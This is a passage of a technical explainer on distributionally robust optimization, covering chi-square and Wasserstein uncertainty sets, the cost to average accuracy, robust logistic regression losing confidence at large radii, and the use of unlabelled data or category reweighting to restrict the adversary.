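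Informative inputs help little if the model is too simple to use them. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give an example in which the boundary between classes is different for the majority and the minority. A linear classifier, which has only one straight boundary, correctly classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority when trained with ERM, and 83% and 82% when trained with DRO. A more flexible model could follow both boundaries if the inputs show which one applies.

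*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes this as a rise in average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. Those averages weight the two groups equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population, DRO lowers the population average. With a 90% majority, the average falls from 93.1% to 82.9%.

Extra capacity can also remove the trade-off only on the training set, as it nearly did on CelebA. Regularisation brings the trade-off back. Słowik and Bottou suggest thinking of regularisation as replacing each training example with a small cloud of similar examples, so that the model cannot fit all of them perfectly.

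### The cost as the price of a different mixture

In the constant-prediction example, group DRO's prediction of 0.5 is the one that ERM would make if half the outcomes were ones. The expected loss of a prediction $c$ when a share $q$ of outcomes are ones can be rewritten as

$$L(c,q) = q(1-q) + (c-q)^2.$$

No constant prediction can avoid the first term. The second is the extra error from predicting for a different mixture, and it grows with the square of the distance between the assumed share and the true one. When the true share is 0.1, training for a share of 0.5 adds four times as much error as training for 0.3, because 0.5 is twice as far from 0.1.

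A small increase in robustness therefore raises the average loss only slightly. Moving the prediction from 0.10 to 0.15 raises the average loss by 0.0025 and lowers the minority's loss by 0.0875. Other smooth losses behave similarly, because the average loss is flat at its minimum while the minority's loss usually has a slope there.

Słowik and Bottou's first theorem supports this reading of DRO as training on another mixture when there are finitely many groups and their expected losses are differentiable in the model's parameters. At any local minimum of the DRO problem, some mixture of the groups has an expected loss with zero gradient. Otherwise, a small step in some direction would lower every group's loss, including the highest, so the point could not be a local minimum.

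If the losses are convex in the parameters, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The DRO solution then also minimises the average loss on a suitably reweighted dataset. (If several models minimise that average, ordinary training may find a different one.)

A second theorem extends the zero-gradient result to infinite uncertainty sets under stricter conditions. The set must be tight, meaning that for any small $\varepsilon$, one bounded region contains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability of every distribution in the set. The gradient of the loss must also be bounded and vary smoothly enough. Any set of image distributions is tight because pixel values have limits. The set of all bell curves with unit variance, centred anywhere on the real line, is not tight, and mixtures of these curves can spread out forever without approaching any distribution.

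Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give the example of two groups with losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny quadratic term. The higher of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, so this is the DRO solution. But the equal mixture has a local maximum there, so ordinary training on that mixture would move away from it. They expect such cases to be rare in large networks, whose losses tend to curve upwards or hardly curve at all along the path of training, but they say this needs more evidence.

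The converse theorem requires subtracting a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum. If each $r_g$ equals that group's loss at a local minimum of the loss on a mixture, that point is also a local minimum of this calibrated DRO problem. Even the ERM prediction of 0.1 is a local minimum when the constants are 0.01 for the zeros and 0.81 for the ones, so ordinary training amounts to DRO that tolerates very high losses in the minority.

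The mixture that DRO trains for depends on both how difficult the groups are and how common they may become. Słowik and Bottou describe a group whose examples come from bad cameras. Its loss is high under any model, so DRO without calibration concentrates on it, which improves its results slightly but makes results elsewhere much worse. Better photographs would help more than a different objective.

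### The variance formula for a chi-square ball

For a chi-square ball one can calculate the worst-case weights directly. Let $\bar\ell$ be the mean of the losses $\ell_i$ on the $N$ training examples and $s^2$ their variance. Write each weight as $w_i = 1 + u_i$. The $u_i$ average to zero, and their mean square is at most $\rho$. The weighted loss is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \ell_i \;=\; \bar\ell + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell) \;\le\; \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho\, s^2}.$$

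The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. The two sides are equal when

$$w_i = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s},$$

so the adversary raises an example's weight in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the mean. These weights are allowed only if none is negative, which requires $\sqrt{\rho}\,(\bar\ell - \ell_{\min}) \le s$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss. Under that condition the worst-case risk is exactly $\bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho s^2}$. At larger radii the expression is only an upper bound.

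The ERM prediction of 0.1 meets the condition up to a radius of 9, where all the weight is on the ones and the worst-case risk reaches its maximum of 0.81. The formula can fail at a much smaller radius when a few examples are unusually easy, because their weights reach zero first. If 10% of examples have a low loss and the other 90% share a higher one, the formula holds only up to a radius of 1/9. Kuhn and colleagues note that most other f-divergences resemble the chi-square divergence when the weights are near 1, so a similar formula often holds approximately when the radius is small.

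Adding the standard deviation of the loss directly to the average loss generally gives a non-convex objective, even when the loss is convex. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses the robust problem as a substitute because it stays convex.

The formula also implies that a small ball barely reduces average accuracy when the spread of the losses hardly changes for models near the average-loss minimiser, because the penalty then does not favour moving away from it. Duchi and Namkoong show that this condition holds for linear regression with the correct model and Gaussian noise.

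### When the penalty improves ordinary generalisation

ERM chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the sample. That average is less reliable when a model's losses vary widely, since its standard error is the standard deviation of the losses divided by $\sqrt{N}$. ERM can therefore choose a model whose average loss is low only by chance. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) calls this the optimism bias of sample averages and explains that a variance penalty reduces it.

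For this purpose the ball should shrink as the sample grows. With a radius of $2k/N$, where $k$ sets the level of confidence, the penalty is $\sqrt{2k}$ times the standard error. Duchi and Namkoong find that, in large samples and under standard smoothness conditions, the extra average loss is at most of order $k/N$, so it disappears as data accumulate. With a fixed radius, which someone might choose to guard against a real shift, the penalty remains however much data there is.

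Duchi and Namkoong also construct a problem in which the robust method beats ERM. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that equals $-1$, 0 or 1. The value 0 has probability $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the other two are equally likely. The true median is 0, but if more than half of the sample is 1, ERM returns 1. With 10,000 observations, ERM returns 1 or $-1$ at least 30% of the time, and its expected loss is then 0.01 above the minimum. They define the loss so that the estimate 0 has the same loss on every observation and therefore incurs no variance penalty.

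They prove that the robust estimate's excess loss is, with high probability, at most $45\log N/N$, which shrinks much faster than ERM's $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the constant is so large that this bound falls below $1/\sqrt{N}$ only when $N$ exceeds roughly 330,000, although the estimate may well do better than the bound in smaller samples.

In their experiment with real data, the model predicted whether an HIV enzyme would cut each of 6,590 protein fragments. The enzyme cuts about a fifth of them. The table compares ERM with the robust model at $k = 10{,}000$ (a radius of about 3.4), with results averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

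| Measure | ERM | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Test error, all fragments | 6.39% | 5.67% |
| Test error, fragments the enzyme cuts | 18.79% | 14.65% |
| Test error, other fragments | 3.17% | 3.32% |
| Training error, all fragments | 5.52% | 2.39% |
| Logistic loss on test data | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| Logistic loss on training data | 0.159 | 0.283 |

The robust model was more accurate on average as well as on the rarer class, but better generalisation doesn't seem to be the reason, because the gap between training and test error grew from 0.9 to 3.3 points. The robust model made fewer errors even on the training data, although its logistic loss rose on both the training and test sets. ERM had the lowest logistic loss but not the fewest errors. Duchi and Namkoong report this divergence and say they cannot explain it.

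A second experiment, on about 800,000 Reuters news articles, shows that the benefit has a limit. Economics was the rarest of the four topics. Setting $k = 100{,}000$ raised the share of economics articles that the classifier found from 67.6% to 76.8%, but lowered the share of its economics labels that were correct from 89.0% to 86.6%. Raising $k$ tenfold increased the share of economics articles found by only another three percentage points, and lowered the share of correct labels to 74.8%.

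Robust methods can also lose little performance in practice when no shift occurs. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) trained rules for deciding who should receive a treatment, using data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The robust rules did better than standard ones when the training and test counties differed, and remained competitive when there was no shift.

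### When the adversary can change the inputs

A Wasserstein adversary moves the inputs, which can create a trade-off even with only one group. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, calculated this trade-off for infinite data, which removes sampling error. In their setting, the labels stay fixed and the radius $\rho$ limits the root-mean-square distance the inputs move.

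For linear regression with squared loss and coefficients $\theta$, they prove that the worst-case risk is

$$\Big(\sqrt{R(\theta)} + \rho\,\lVert\theta\rVert\Big)^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the coefficient vector. A model with larger coefficients reacts more strongly when an input moves, so the adversary can do it more harm. A chi-square ball penalises uneven losses, whereas this ball penalises sensitivity to the inputs.

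Mehrabi and colleagues minimise $\lambda R(\theta)$ plus the worst-case risk for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The solutions form a curve of models, from ordinary least squares at one end to DRO at the other, where neither risk can fall without the other rising. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every model on the curve is the true coefficient vector multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The following values are calculated from their formula with the noise variance and the length of the true coefficient vector both set to 1.

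| Radius | Average loss, least squares | Average loss, DRO | Worst-case risk, least squares | Worst-case risk, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 1.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.24 | 2.00 |

At a radius of 0.2, the robust model's average loss is only 4% higher than that of least squares. Above a radius of about 0.71, all its coefficients are zero, so its predictions don't depend on the inputs and its average loss is twice that of least squares. The formula implies that if the labels contained no noise, the true coefficients would minimise both the average and worst-case risks at any radius below 1, so robustness would not increase the average loss.

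The trade-off can also vanish in classification. For two Gaussian classes with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Mehrabi and colleagues show that the same linear classifier minimises both average and worst-case error if the adversary's changes to the inputs are measured by Euclidean distance. With other distances, the two aims can conflict. The paper's trade-off curves for those cases are less certain because the derivation treats the error rate as a convex function of the parameters. It isn't convex, so minimising weighted sums of the two errors may miss part of the curve.

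Mehrabi and colleagues also tested whether a larger model removes the trade-off. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 250 to 1,000 units, adjusting only the output weights, to learn a noisy quadratic function of ten inputs. Wider networks had lower average and worst-case risks, but the trade-off curve between the two did not become shorter. Extra capacity removed the conflict in the constant-prediction example because the input determined the label. In this task, the noise remains at any width, and a network that fits the function must change its output when its inputs change. The calculation relies on an approximation for small radii, and they call it only a first attempt to test whether richer models can escape the trade-off.

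## Why can a robust classifier lose all confidence in its predictions?

For logistic regression with a Wasserstein ball, the robust objective is the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the coefficients, and the penalty grows with the radius. Above a certain radius, the best coefficients are all zero, so the model gives each class a probability of 0.5 whatever the input. For a similar reason, the predictions of Mehrabi and colleagues' linear regression did not depend on the inputs above a radius of about 0.71. This matters because a ball that contains the true distribution is often much larger than these thresholds.

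### How the worst case becomes a penalty

Logistic regression multiplies the features $x$ by coefficients $\theta$ to get a score $\theta\cdot x$. It gives the label $y$, which is $1$ or $-1$, the probability $1/(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x})$, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the adversary may move the features but must leave the labels alone, and the radius $\rho$ limits the average distance moved. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, showed that the robust problem is then

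$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}\big) \;+\; \rho\,\lVert\theta\rVert_* .$$

The dual norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ is the most that the score can change when an input moves by one unit. If we measure the movement by Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of $\theta$. If we measure it by the largest change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is the lasso penalty.

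The penalty arises because the loss never changes faster than the score. Moving an input a distance $t$ therefore raises its loss by at most $t\lVert\theta\rVert_*$, and an average movement of $\rho$ raises the average loss by at most $\rho\lVert\theta\rVert_*$. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by leaving nearly all the probability in place and moving a tiny fraction extremely far to the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss grows almost one for one with the score. The distributions that determine the penalty thus contain a few implausibly distant outliers. If the features have natural limits, such outliers are impossible and the formula overstates the true worst case.

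Similar results hold for other models. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) covers support vector machines as well as logistic regression. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the same rule for several classification losses: the radius is the weight of the penalty, and the way of measuring movement determines the penalty's norm. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes the penalty's weight in regression as the radius times the growth rate of the loss. Kuhn and colleagues think this link between robustness and regularisation helps explain why regularisation works so well in practice.

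If the adversary may also flip labels, with each flip counting as a distance of $\kappa$, the objective gains another penalty on examples whose scores are far on the correct side of the boundary, because flipping their labels increases the loss most. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret $\kappa$ as the level of trust in the training labels.

### The radius at which the coefficients vanish

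At $\theta = 0$ every example has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Moving away from zero lowers the average loss at a rate given by the vector

$$g = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i .$$

Because the logistic loss is convex, it lies above its tangent at zero, so the average loss is at least $\log 2 - g\cdot\theta$. The definition of the dual norm gives $g\cdot\theta \le \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\theta\rVert_*$, where $\lVert g\rVert$ uses the same norm as the movement of the features. Adding the penalty shows that the robust objective is at least

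$$\log 2 + \big(\rho - \lVert g\rVert\big)\lVert\theta\rVert_* .$$

If $\rho$ exceeds $\lVert g\rVert$, any non-zero coefficient raises the objective above $\log 2$, so the unique solution is $\theta = 0$. If $\rho$ is smaller, a short step from zero in a suitable direction reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty, so the model uses its inputs.

When the two classes are equally common, the threshold $\lVert g\rVert$ is a quarter of the distance between their mean inputs. With one feature and class means of $1$ and $-1$, it is 0.5. The threshold doesn't depend on how widely the inputs spread around those means.

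In the simplest case, one feature always equals the label, so the data contain no noise. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a coefficient of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for a radius $\rho$ up to 0.5, so the model's confidence is $1-\rho$.

| Radius | Coefficient | Confidence | Average loss | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
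| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Accuracy stays at 100% at every radius below 0.5, even as the model's confidence falls. With several features, the direction of the coefficients also changes. Under Euclidean movement, a model just below the threshold classifies along the line joining the two class means, which may still work quite well. Under the lasso penalty, it normally keeps only the feature with the largest entry in $g$.

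Here, shifting every example by 1 towards the other class would make the class means coincide. The adversary can remove all the model's confidence with an average shift of only 0.5, because a few distant outliers harm a logistic model more than a uniform shift does.

With an intercept, the model predicts the class frequencies once the other coefficients reach zero. If 80% of the training labels are positive, it gives every example a 0.8 probability of being positive. An adversary that can flip labels may be able to make the classes equally frequent, which moves the prediction back to 0.5.

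Label flips also lower the threshold radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues simulated 100 training examples with ten normally distributed features and let the adversary flip labels, counting each flip as a distance of 1. The coefficients were close to zero at radii of 0.1 and above. With fixed labels and unlimited data from the same population, the threshold from the formula is about 0.21.

### How large a ball must be to contain the true distribution

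In that simulation, a new input typically lies more than 2 units from the nearest of the 100 training inputs. Turning the sample into the true distribution requires moving probability mass at least that far on average, so a ball that contains the true distribution needs a radius of more than 2, at least 20 times the radius at which the coefficients vanish. More data would reduce the required radius, but slowly when there are many features.

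The same thing happens with real data. Frogner and colleagues measured performance by the likelihood, the average probability that the model assigns to the correct class on test data. In the breast cancer experiment with 20 labelled cases, where the model lost all confidence long before the ball reached the test data, the likelihood peaked at a radius of about 1% of the distance to the test distribution. On six more tasks with 100 labelled examples each, including telling the letters C and E apart and classifying mushrooms, the likelihood again rose and then fell, peaking at a radius far too small to cover the true distribution. In most cases the model had no confidence left by the time the ball was large enough to cover it.

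They then tested the guarantee directly. For each training sample, they calculated the smallest radius at which the ball contained the whole dataset, trained the robust model at that radius, and recorded its worst-case risk. On all but one of their 14 datasets, the bound was vacuous at every sample size they tried, up to 1,000 labels. It guaranteed a likelihood of 0.5, which a model that always predicts 0.5 achieves on any data.

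### Choosing a radius that predicts well

The radius is usually chosen by cross-validation, which involves training on part of the labelled data, measuring performance on the rest, and keeping the radius that performs best. This works well if the only goal is regularisation. Across six classification tasks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found that robust logistic regression was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. On breast cancer data, for example, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.8%.

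Frogner and colleagues object that a radius chosen in this way loses the guarantee that the ball was meant to provide, because the ball does not contain the true distribution. They also found that a model trained for one radius can do badly against distributions slightly outside it. In the one-feature example, the model trained at a radius of 0.01 has a worst-case risk of 0.06 at that radius but 0.52 at a radius of 0.11, where a model trained for the larger radius would have 0.35. Each extra unit of radius adds $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ to the worst-case risk, and a small training radius leaves the coefficients large, so the risk rises steeply.

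Another simulation by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues seems to contradict this. Accuracy rose with the radius and then fell. By their account, the fall began only once the ball contained the true distribution with high confidence. With 1,000 training examples and ten features, a radius of about 0.003 gave 95% confidence. If they are right, the same radius would both maximize accuracy and make the ball likely to contain the true distribution.

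However, they recorded how often the worst-case risk exceeded the loss on test data, which can happen even when the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. Here the ball must not have contained it, because new inputs lie hundreds of times farther than 0.003 from the nearest training example. The bound held because the penalty made up for the training loss underestimating the test loss. Frogner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for distributions without heavy tails, a bound can hold even when the set is too small to contain the true distribution.

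A small, cross-validated radius can still give a valid bound on the loss for new data from the same source. But it gives no guarantee for shifts larger than the radius, and protection against shifts is usually the reason for choosing a robust model.

### Restricting the adversary with unlabelled data

Frogner and colleagues keep the large radius but remove unrealistic distributions from the ball. Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful even when labels are scarce. For example, a hospital may have thousands of scans but diagnoses for only a few. The scans show which inputs occur and how often, so distributions that don't match them can be excluded.

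The new uncertainty set contains the distributions that lie within the Wasserstein ball around the labelled data, have the same input distribution as the unlabelled data, and give each label $k$ a frequency between $\underline p_k$ and $\overline p_k$. The adversary can therefore no longer move probability to remote outliers. It can only assign labels to inputs that really occur, within the limits set by the Wasserstein ball and the label frequencies.

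In the one-feature example, half the unlabelled inputs would be $1$ and half $-1$. If flipping a label counts as a large distance, the adversary does best by exchanging examples between the two positions, which moves each by a distance of 2. With a radius of $\rho$, it can therefore mislabel a share $\rho/2$ of the inputs. The model's confidence becomes $1-\rho/2$, which falls to 0.5 at a radius of 1, twice the earlier threshold.

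The benefit should be larger on real data, because the labelled inputs don't already match the unlabelled ones. The adversary must then use much of the radius to move the labelled examples to where the unlabelled inputs are, whereas with an ordinary ball it could use all of the radius to raise the loss. If the radius is too small for the matching, no distribution meets all the conditions and the set is empty.

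The restricted problem looks hard to solve, since matching the inputs imposes a condition on every possible region of the input space. Frogner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a problem with finitely many variables:

$$\min_{\theta,a,b,u,v}\; a\rho + \frac1N\sum_i b_i + \sum_k\big(u_k\overline p_k - v_k\underline p_k\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{i,k}\big\{\ell(\theta;x,k) - a\,d\big((x,k),z_i\big) - b_i - u_k + v_k\big\}\Big],$$

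where $a$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ cannot be negative, and $x$ is drawn from the unlabelled data.

The new variables adjust the loss that the adversary maximizes. The loss falls by $a$ for each unit of transport cost and by $b_i$ for using labelled example $z_i$ (a negative $b_i$ increases the loss). The variables $u_k$ and $v_k$ raise or lower the penalty for choosing label $k$ so that its frequency stays within the limits. For each unlabelled input, the adversary chooses the label and the labelled example that give the highest adjusted loss.

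At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of unlabelled inputs, finds the adversary's choice for each, and adjusts the model and the Lagrange multipliers by a small gradient step. If the set contains the true distribution, any permitted multipliers give a valid upper bound on the true expected loss, so stopping early loosens the bound without invalidating it. One still has to estimate the average over inputs, but the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of unlabelled examples, which are easy to obtain.

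The radius also needs a different selection rule. When Frogner and colleagues increased it from the smallest feasible value, the likelihood stayed flat without peaking, and beyond some radius confidence dropped sharply. They therefore recommend the largest radius that keeps confidence above a chosen level. In their experiments, requiring a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled inputs was often enough to make the ball contain the true distribution.

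This rule doesn't use up any labelled data, which helps when there are only 20 labels. But a model can be confident and wrong, and the rule doesn't test whether the ball contains the true distribution. It also works only if confident predictions are possible. If even the best model would give most cases a probability of about 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 will reject sensible radii.

### What the restriction achieved

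The tests used the same 14 datasets. For each labelled sample, they also used the same radius as ordinary robust training, so any difference in the guarantee comes from the extra information. They compared two levels of knowledge about the labels. Under the strong prior, the method uses the exact frequency of each label, perhaps from a census or medical statistics. Under the weak prior, it uses only 95% confidence intervals for those frequencies, calculated from the labelled sample.

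| Training | What the adversary must respect | Datasets with a vacuous bound at every sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wasserstein DRO | Radius only | 13 of 14 |
| Unlabelled data, weak prior | Radius, inputs, estimated label intervals | 3 of 14 |
| Unlabelled data, strong prior | Radius, inputs, exact label frequencies | 0 of 14 |

The strong prior could also give much tighter bounds with fewer labels. Small samples alone give loose bounds. If 10 of 20 labelled cases are positive, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 27% to 73%, so the adversary can choose from a wide range of shares. With 500 positives among 1,000 cases, the interval runs only from 47% to 53%.

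The three datasets on which the weak prior failed were difficult, and ordinary logistic regression also predicted poorly on them. When the inputs hardly predict the labels, a robust model can be confident only if its uncertainty set excludes distributions that may be true. The strong prior still gave a useful bound on these datasets, which shows how much the label frequencies alone can contribute.

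Frogner and colleagues stress that these figures concern guarantees and don't compare accuracy on new data. The figures also depend on a radius calculated from the full labelled dataset, which nobody has in practice. A user would have to rely on the confidence rule and could not be certain that the guarantee held.

The same restricted adversary also helped with active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. A standard heuristic picks the example whose label would change the model most. Frogner and colleagues built a robust version that often learned faster than both the original heuristic and random selection.

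The main drawback is computing time, because each gradient step compares every sampled input with every labelled example and every possible label. With a batch of 100 inputs, 1,000 labelled examples and two classes, each step involves 200,000 combinations. The time per step grows in proportion to the number of labelled examples, and Frogner and colleagues say that this might make large labelled datasets impractical. They suggest parallel computing as one way to address this. The computing time is modest for the small samples where ordinary robust training fails most badly.

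### When the unlabelled data are wrong

The restriction requires the inputs to follow the same distribution as the unlabelled data exactly. Suppose a hospital collects its unlabelled scans on one machine and then uses the model with another, which produces brighter images. The distribution in use is now outside the uncertainty set, and increasing the radius doesn't help because the condition on the inputs applies at every radius. The computed bound may look as good as before, but it doesn't apply to the new scans. Errors in recording the unlabelled inputs cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

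The remedy thus recovers confidence partly by giving up the original ball's protection against changes in the inputs, though it still protects against mistakes about which labels belong to which inputs. Someone who knows where the model will be used can avoid this problem by collecting the unlabelled data there. The bound requires only that the distribution in use belongs to the set, so the labelled examples may come from one hospital and the unlabelled scans from another, provided that the radius is large enough to cover the difference between them. If the place of use is unknown, the exact condition is hard to justify.

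Frogner and colleagues propose softening the constraint by requiring only that the distribution of inputs lie within a second Wasserstein ball around the unlabelled data. They leave this for future work because it is unclear whether the softened problem still reduces to one with finitely many variables.

Whether unlabelled data help depends on what else one assumes. According to the research summarised in *Relatively Smart* (2026), a learning theory paper, unlabelled data do not improve the best achievable worst-case error rate if nothing is known about the distribution, though they can help a great deal for particular input distributions. They can also help when the inputs and the labelling rule are suitably related. Using a Wasserstein ball assumes such a relationship, namely that an input probably has the same label as the labelled examples near it. If this is false, a radius large enough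 to contain the true distribution will again leave the adversary plenty of freedom.

### Later work with two datasets

Later researchers have adopted the idea of intersecting sets built from different data. *Distributionally Robust Data Join* (2022) starts from two datasets that may follow different distributions. If they do, the test distribution must differ from at least one of them. The paper examines for which test distributions the two datasets together can still produce a good predictor.

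*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) uses a second, auxiliary labelled dataset instead of unlabelled inputs. This data might come from another region, an earlier year or a program that generates synthetic records. The method draws one ball around the training data and another around the auxiliary data, and protects the model only against distributions that lie in both. Since neither dataset has to match the true distribution exactly, this avoids the rigid condition on the inputs. But the second ball's radius must be at least the distance between the true distribution and the auxiliary sample, and that distance is rarely known.

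The added flexibility makes the problem much harder to solve. Selvi and colleagues prove that, for the logistic loss, it is NP-hard even when each dataset contains a single example, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. They replace it with a conservative convex approximation. Under this approximation, a badly matched auxiliary dataset has no effect on the model if its radius is set large enough.

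The experiments used ten small classification datasets, with only 15% of each for training. Another 45% was used to fit a generator of synthetic records, which supplied the auxiliary data, and the remaining 40% was the test set. An attacker could shift each test input by up to 0.05 units to cause errors. The intersection of two balls had the lowest mean error on all ten datasets, followed by a single ball. Mixing the synthetic records into the training data did worse than either, although it used the same extra information as the intersection. Results were similar without an attacker.

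However, Selvi and colleagues chose both radii by cross-validation, so their experiment measures predictive accuracy and does not change what Frogner and colleagues found about the guarantee. They also note that the second ball stops being useful when data are abundant. More training data keep shrinking the first ball, but more auxiliary records cannot shrink the second ball's radius below the distance between the two populations.

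## Why can reweighting leave a classifier unchanged, and what does knowledge of the shift add?

An adversary that can reweight each example separately does the most damage by moving weight from the examples a classifier gets right to those it gets wrong. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate, so minimising either one favours the same classifier. A designer who knows something about the coming shift can restrict the adversary, for example by letting only the proportions of named categories change. Training then usually finds a classifier that does better under that shift but worse on average. Even this knowledge may have no effect if the model fits every training example perfectly.

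### Why worst-case error follows ordinary error

The theorem of Hu and colleagues concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under this loss, an f-divergence adversary gains nothing by treating two wrong examples differently. Giving both the average of their weights leaves the weighted error unchanged, and because $f$ is convex, it cannot increase the divergence. The same is true of the right answers. The adversary therefore needs to choose only two numbers, a weight $r_1$ for wrong answers and $r_0$ for right ones. If the ordinary error rate is $p$, its problem is

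$$\max_{r_0,\,r_1 \ge 0} \; p\,r_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (1-p)\,r_0 + p\,r_1 = 1, \quad (1-p)f(r_0) + p f(r_1) \le \rho.$$

The classifier enters this problem only through $p$. For a chi-square ball, the solution is

$$p + \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$$

as long as $p$ is below $1/(1+\rho)$. At higher error rates, the adversary can put all the weight on mistakes, and the worst-case error is 100%.

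With a radius of 1, an ordinary error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 40%, because the adversary weights each wrong answer by 4 and each right answer by 2/3. An ordinary error of 5% becomes about 27%. The worst-case error is far higher than the ordinary error in both cases, but it is still lower for the more accurate classifier. CVaR behaves the same way, turning an error of $p$ into $p/\alpha$, up to 100%.

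The theorem holds for any class of models and any f-divergence ball with a positive radius, on both a finite sample and the whole population. The exception is classifiers whose error the adversary can raise to 100%. At a chi-square radius of 1, these are the classifiers that are wrong at least half the time.

Choosing the regularisation by worst-case error over such a ball therefore gives the same setting as choosing it by ordinary validation error. In the earlier example, classifier A is wrong on 6% of cases, including half the minority, and classifier B is wrong on 10% of each group. At a radius of 1, their worst-case errors are about 30% and 40%, so this form of DRO selects A despite its high error on the minority, whereas group DRO selects B.

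### What changes when training uses a smooth loss

Hu and colleagues extend their result in two ways to the smooth losses that normally replace the 0–1 loss in training.

One theorem assumes unlimited data and a model class that contains every function. It also requires $f$ to be differentiable and the loss to be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it over all functions also minimises the error rate. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses qualify. Robust training then predicts the most likely label for each input, just as ordinary training does. (For inputs to which the adversary gives no weight, the theorem promises only that some robust solution does so.)

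The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain test result are healthy, but the robust model classifies them all as ill. The adversary must have given the ill patients more total weight than the healthy ones. But the model has a higher loss on the healthy patients, so the adversary could raise the weighted loss by moving some weight back to them. This would also make the weights more equal and reduce the divergence, so the original weights cannot have been the worst case. For the same reason, the constant prediction in the first worked example moves from 0.1 towards 0.5 as the radius grows, but never passes it.

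The other theorem covers finite data and restricted models, including neural networks, that output a single score. Every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on badly misclassified examples. With a KL ball, for instance, the adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ falls as the radius grows. At $\gamma = 1$, these weights turn the logistic loss into the exponential loss.

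Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training still optimizes for the best classifier on the training distribution, because under a mild condition the steeper loss is classification-calibrated too. The two classifiers can still differ, because a linear model usually cannot predict the most likely label for every input, and the two losses can then lead to different compromises. In Duchi and Namkoong's HIV experiment, for example, robust training reduced errors on the rarer class. The classifier is exactly unchanged only when the loss is the error rate or the model class is unrestricted.

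### Why an unchanged classifier counts as pessimism

Hu and colleagues call this outcome "too pessimistic", although a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution has lost no average accuracy. They object that the adversary is so powerful that the ordinary classifier is the best defence against it. Someone who uses DRO because they expect a shift gets a loose bound and no extra protection.

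They give two causes. One is that classifiers are trained on a smooth substitute for the error rate. In regression, people often train and test with the same loss, so a steeper loss can protect against a shift. In classification, a steeper loss may make the model more robust as measured by the substitute without making its error rate more robust.

The other cause is the breadth of the uncertainty set. The adversary can set each weight independently, so it can put more weight on a classifier's mistakes throughout the data, even if they have nothing in common. A real shift, such as a rise in the share of older patients, changes the weights of many examples together, including those the classifier gets right.

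### Letting only the proportions of categories change

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to divide the training data into categories and give every example in a category the same weight. If category $z$ makes up a share $p_z$ of the data and the model's expected loss on it is $R_z(\theta)$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \ge 0} \sum_z p_z w_z R_z(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z p_z w_z = 1, \quad \sum_z p_z f(w_z) \le \rho.$$

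For a chi-square ball of moderate radius, the earlier variance formula holds with category losses in place of example losses. At a radius of 1, classifier A now has a worst-case error of 21% and B has one of 10%, so this objective selects B. Group DRO uses the same kind of categories but allows any mixture of them, whereas here the radius limits how far the category proportions can shift.

The user has to supply the categories. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subcategories such as types of flu, or the time and place of collection, since data from the same time and place may well become more or less common together.

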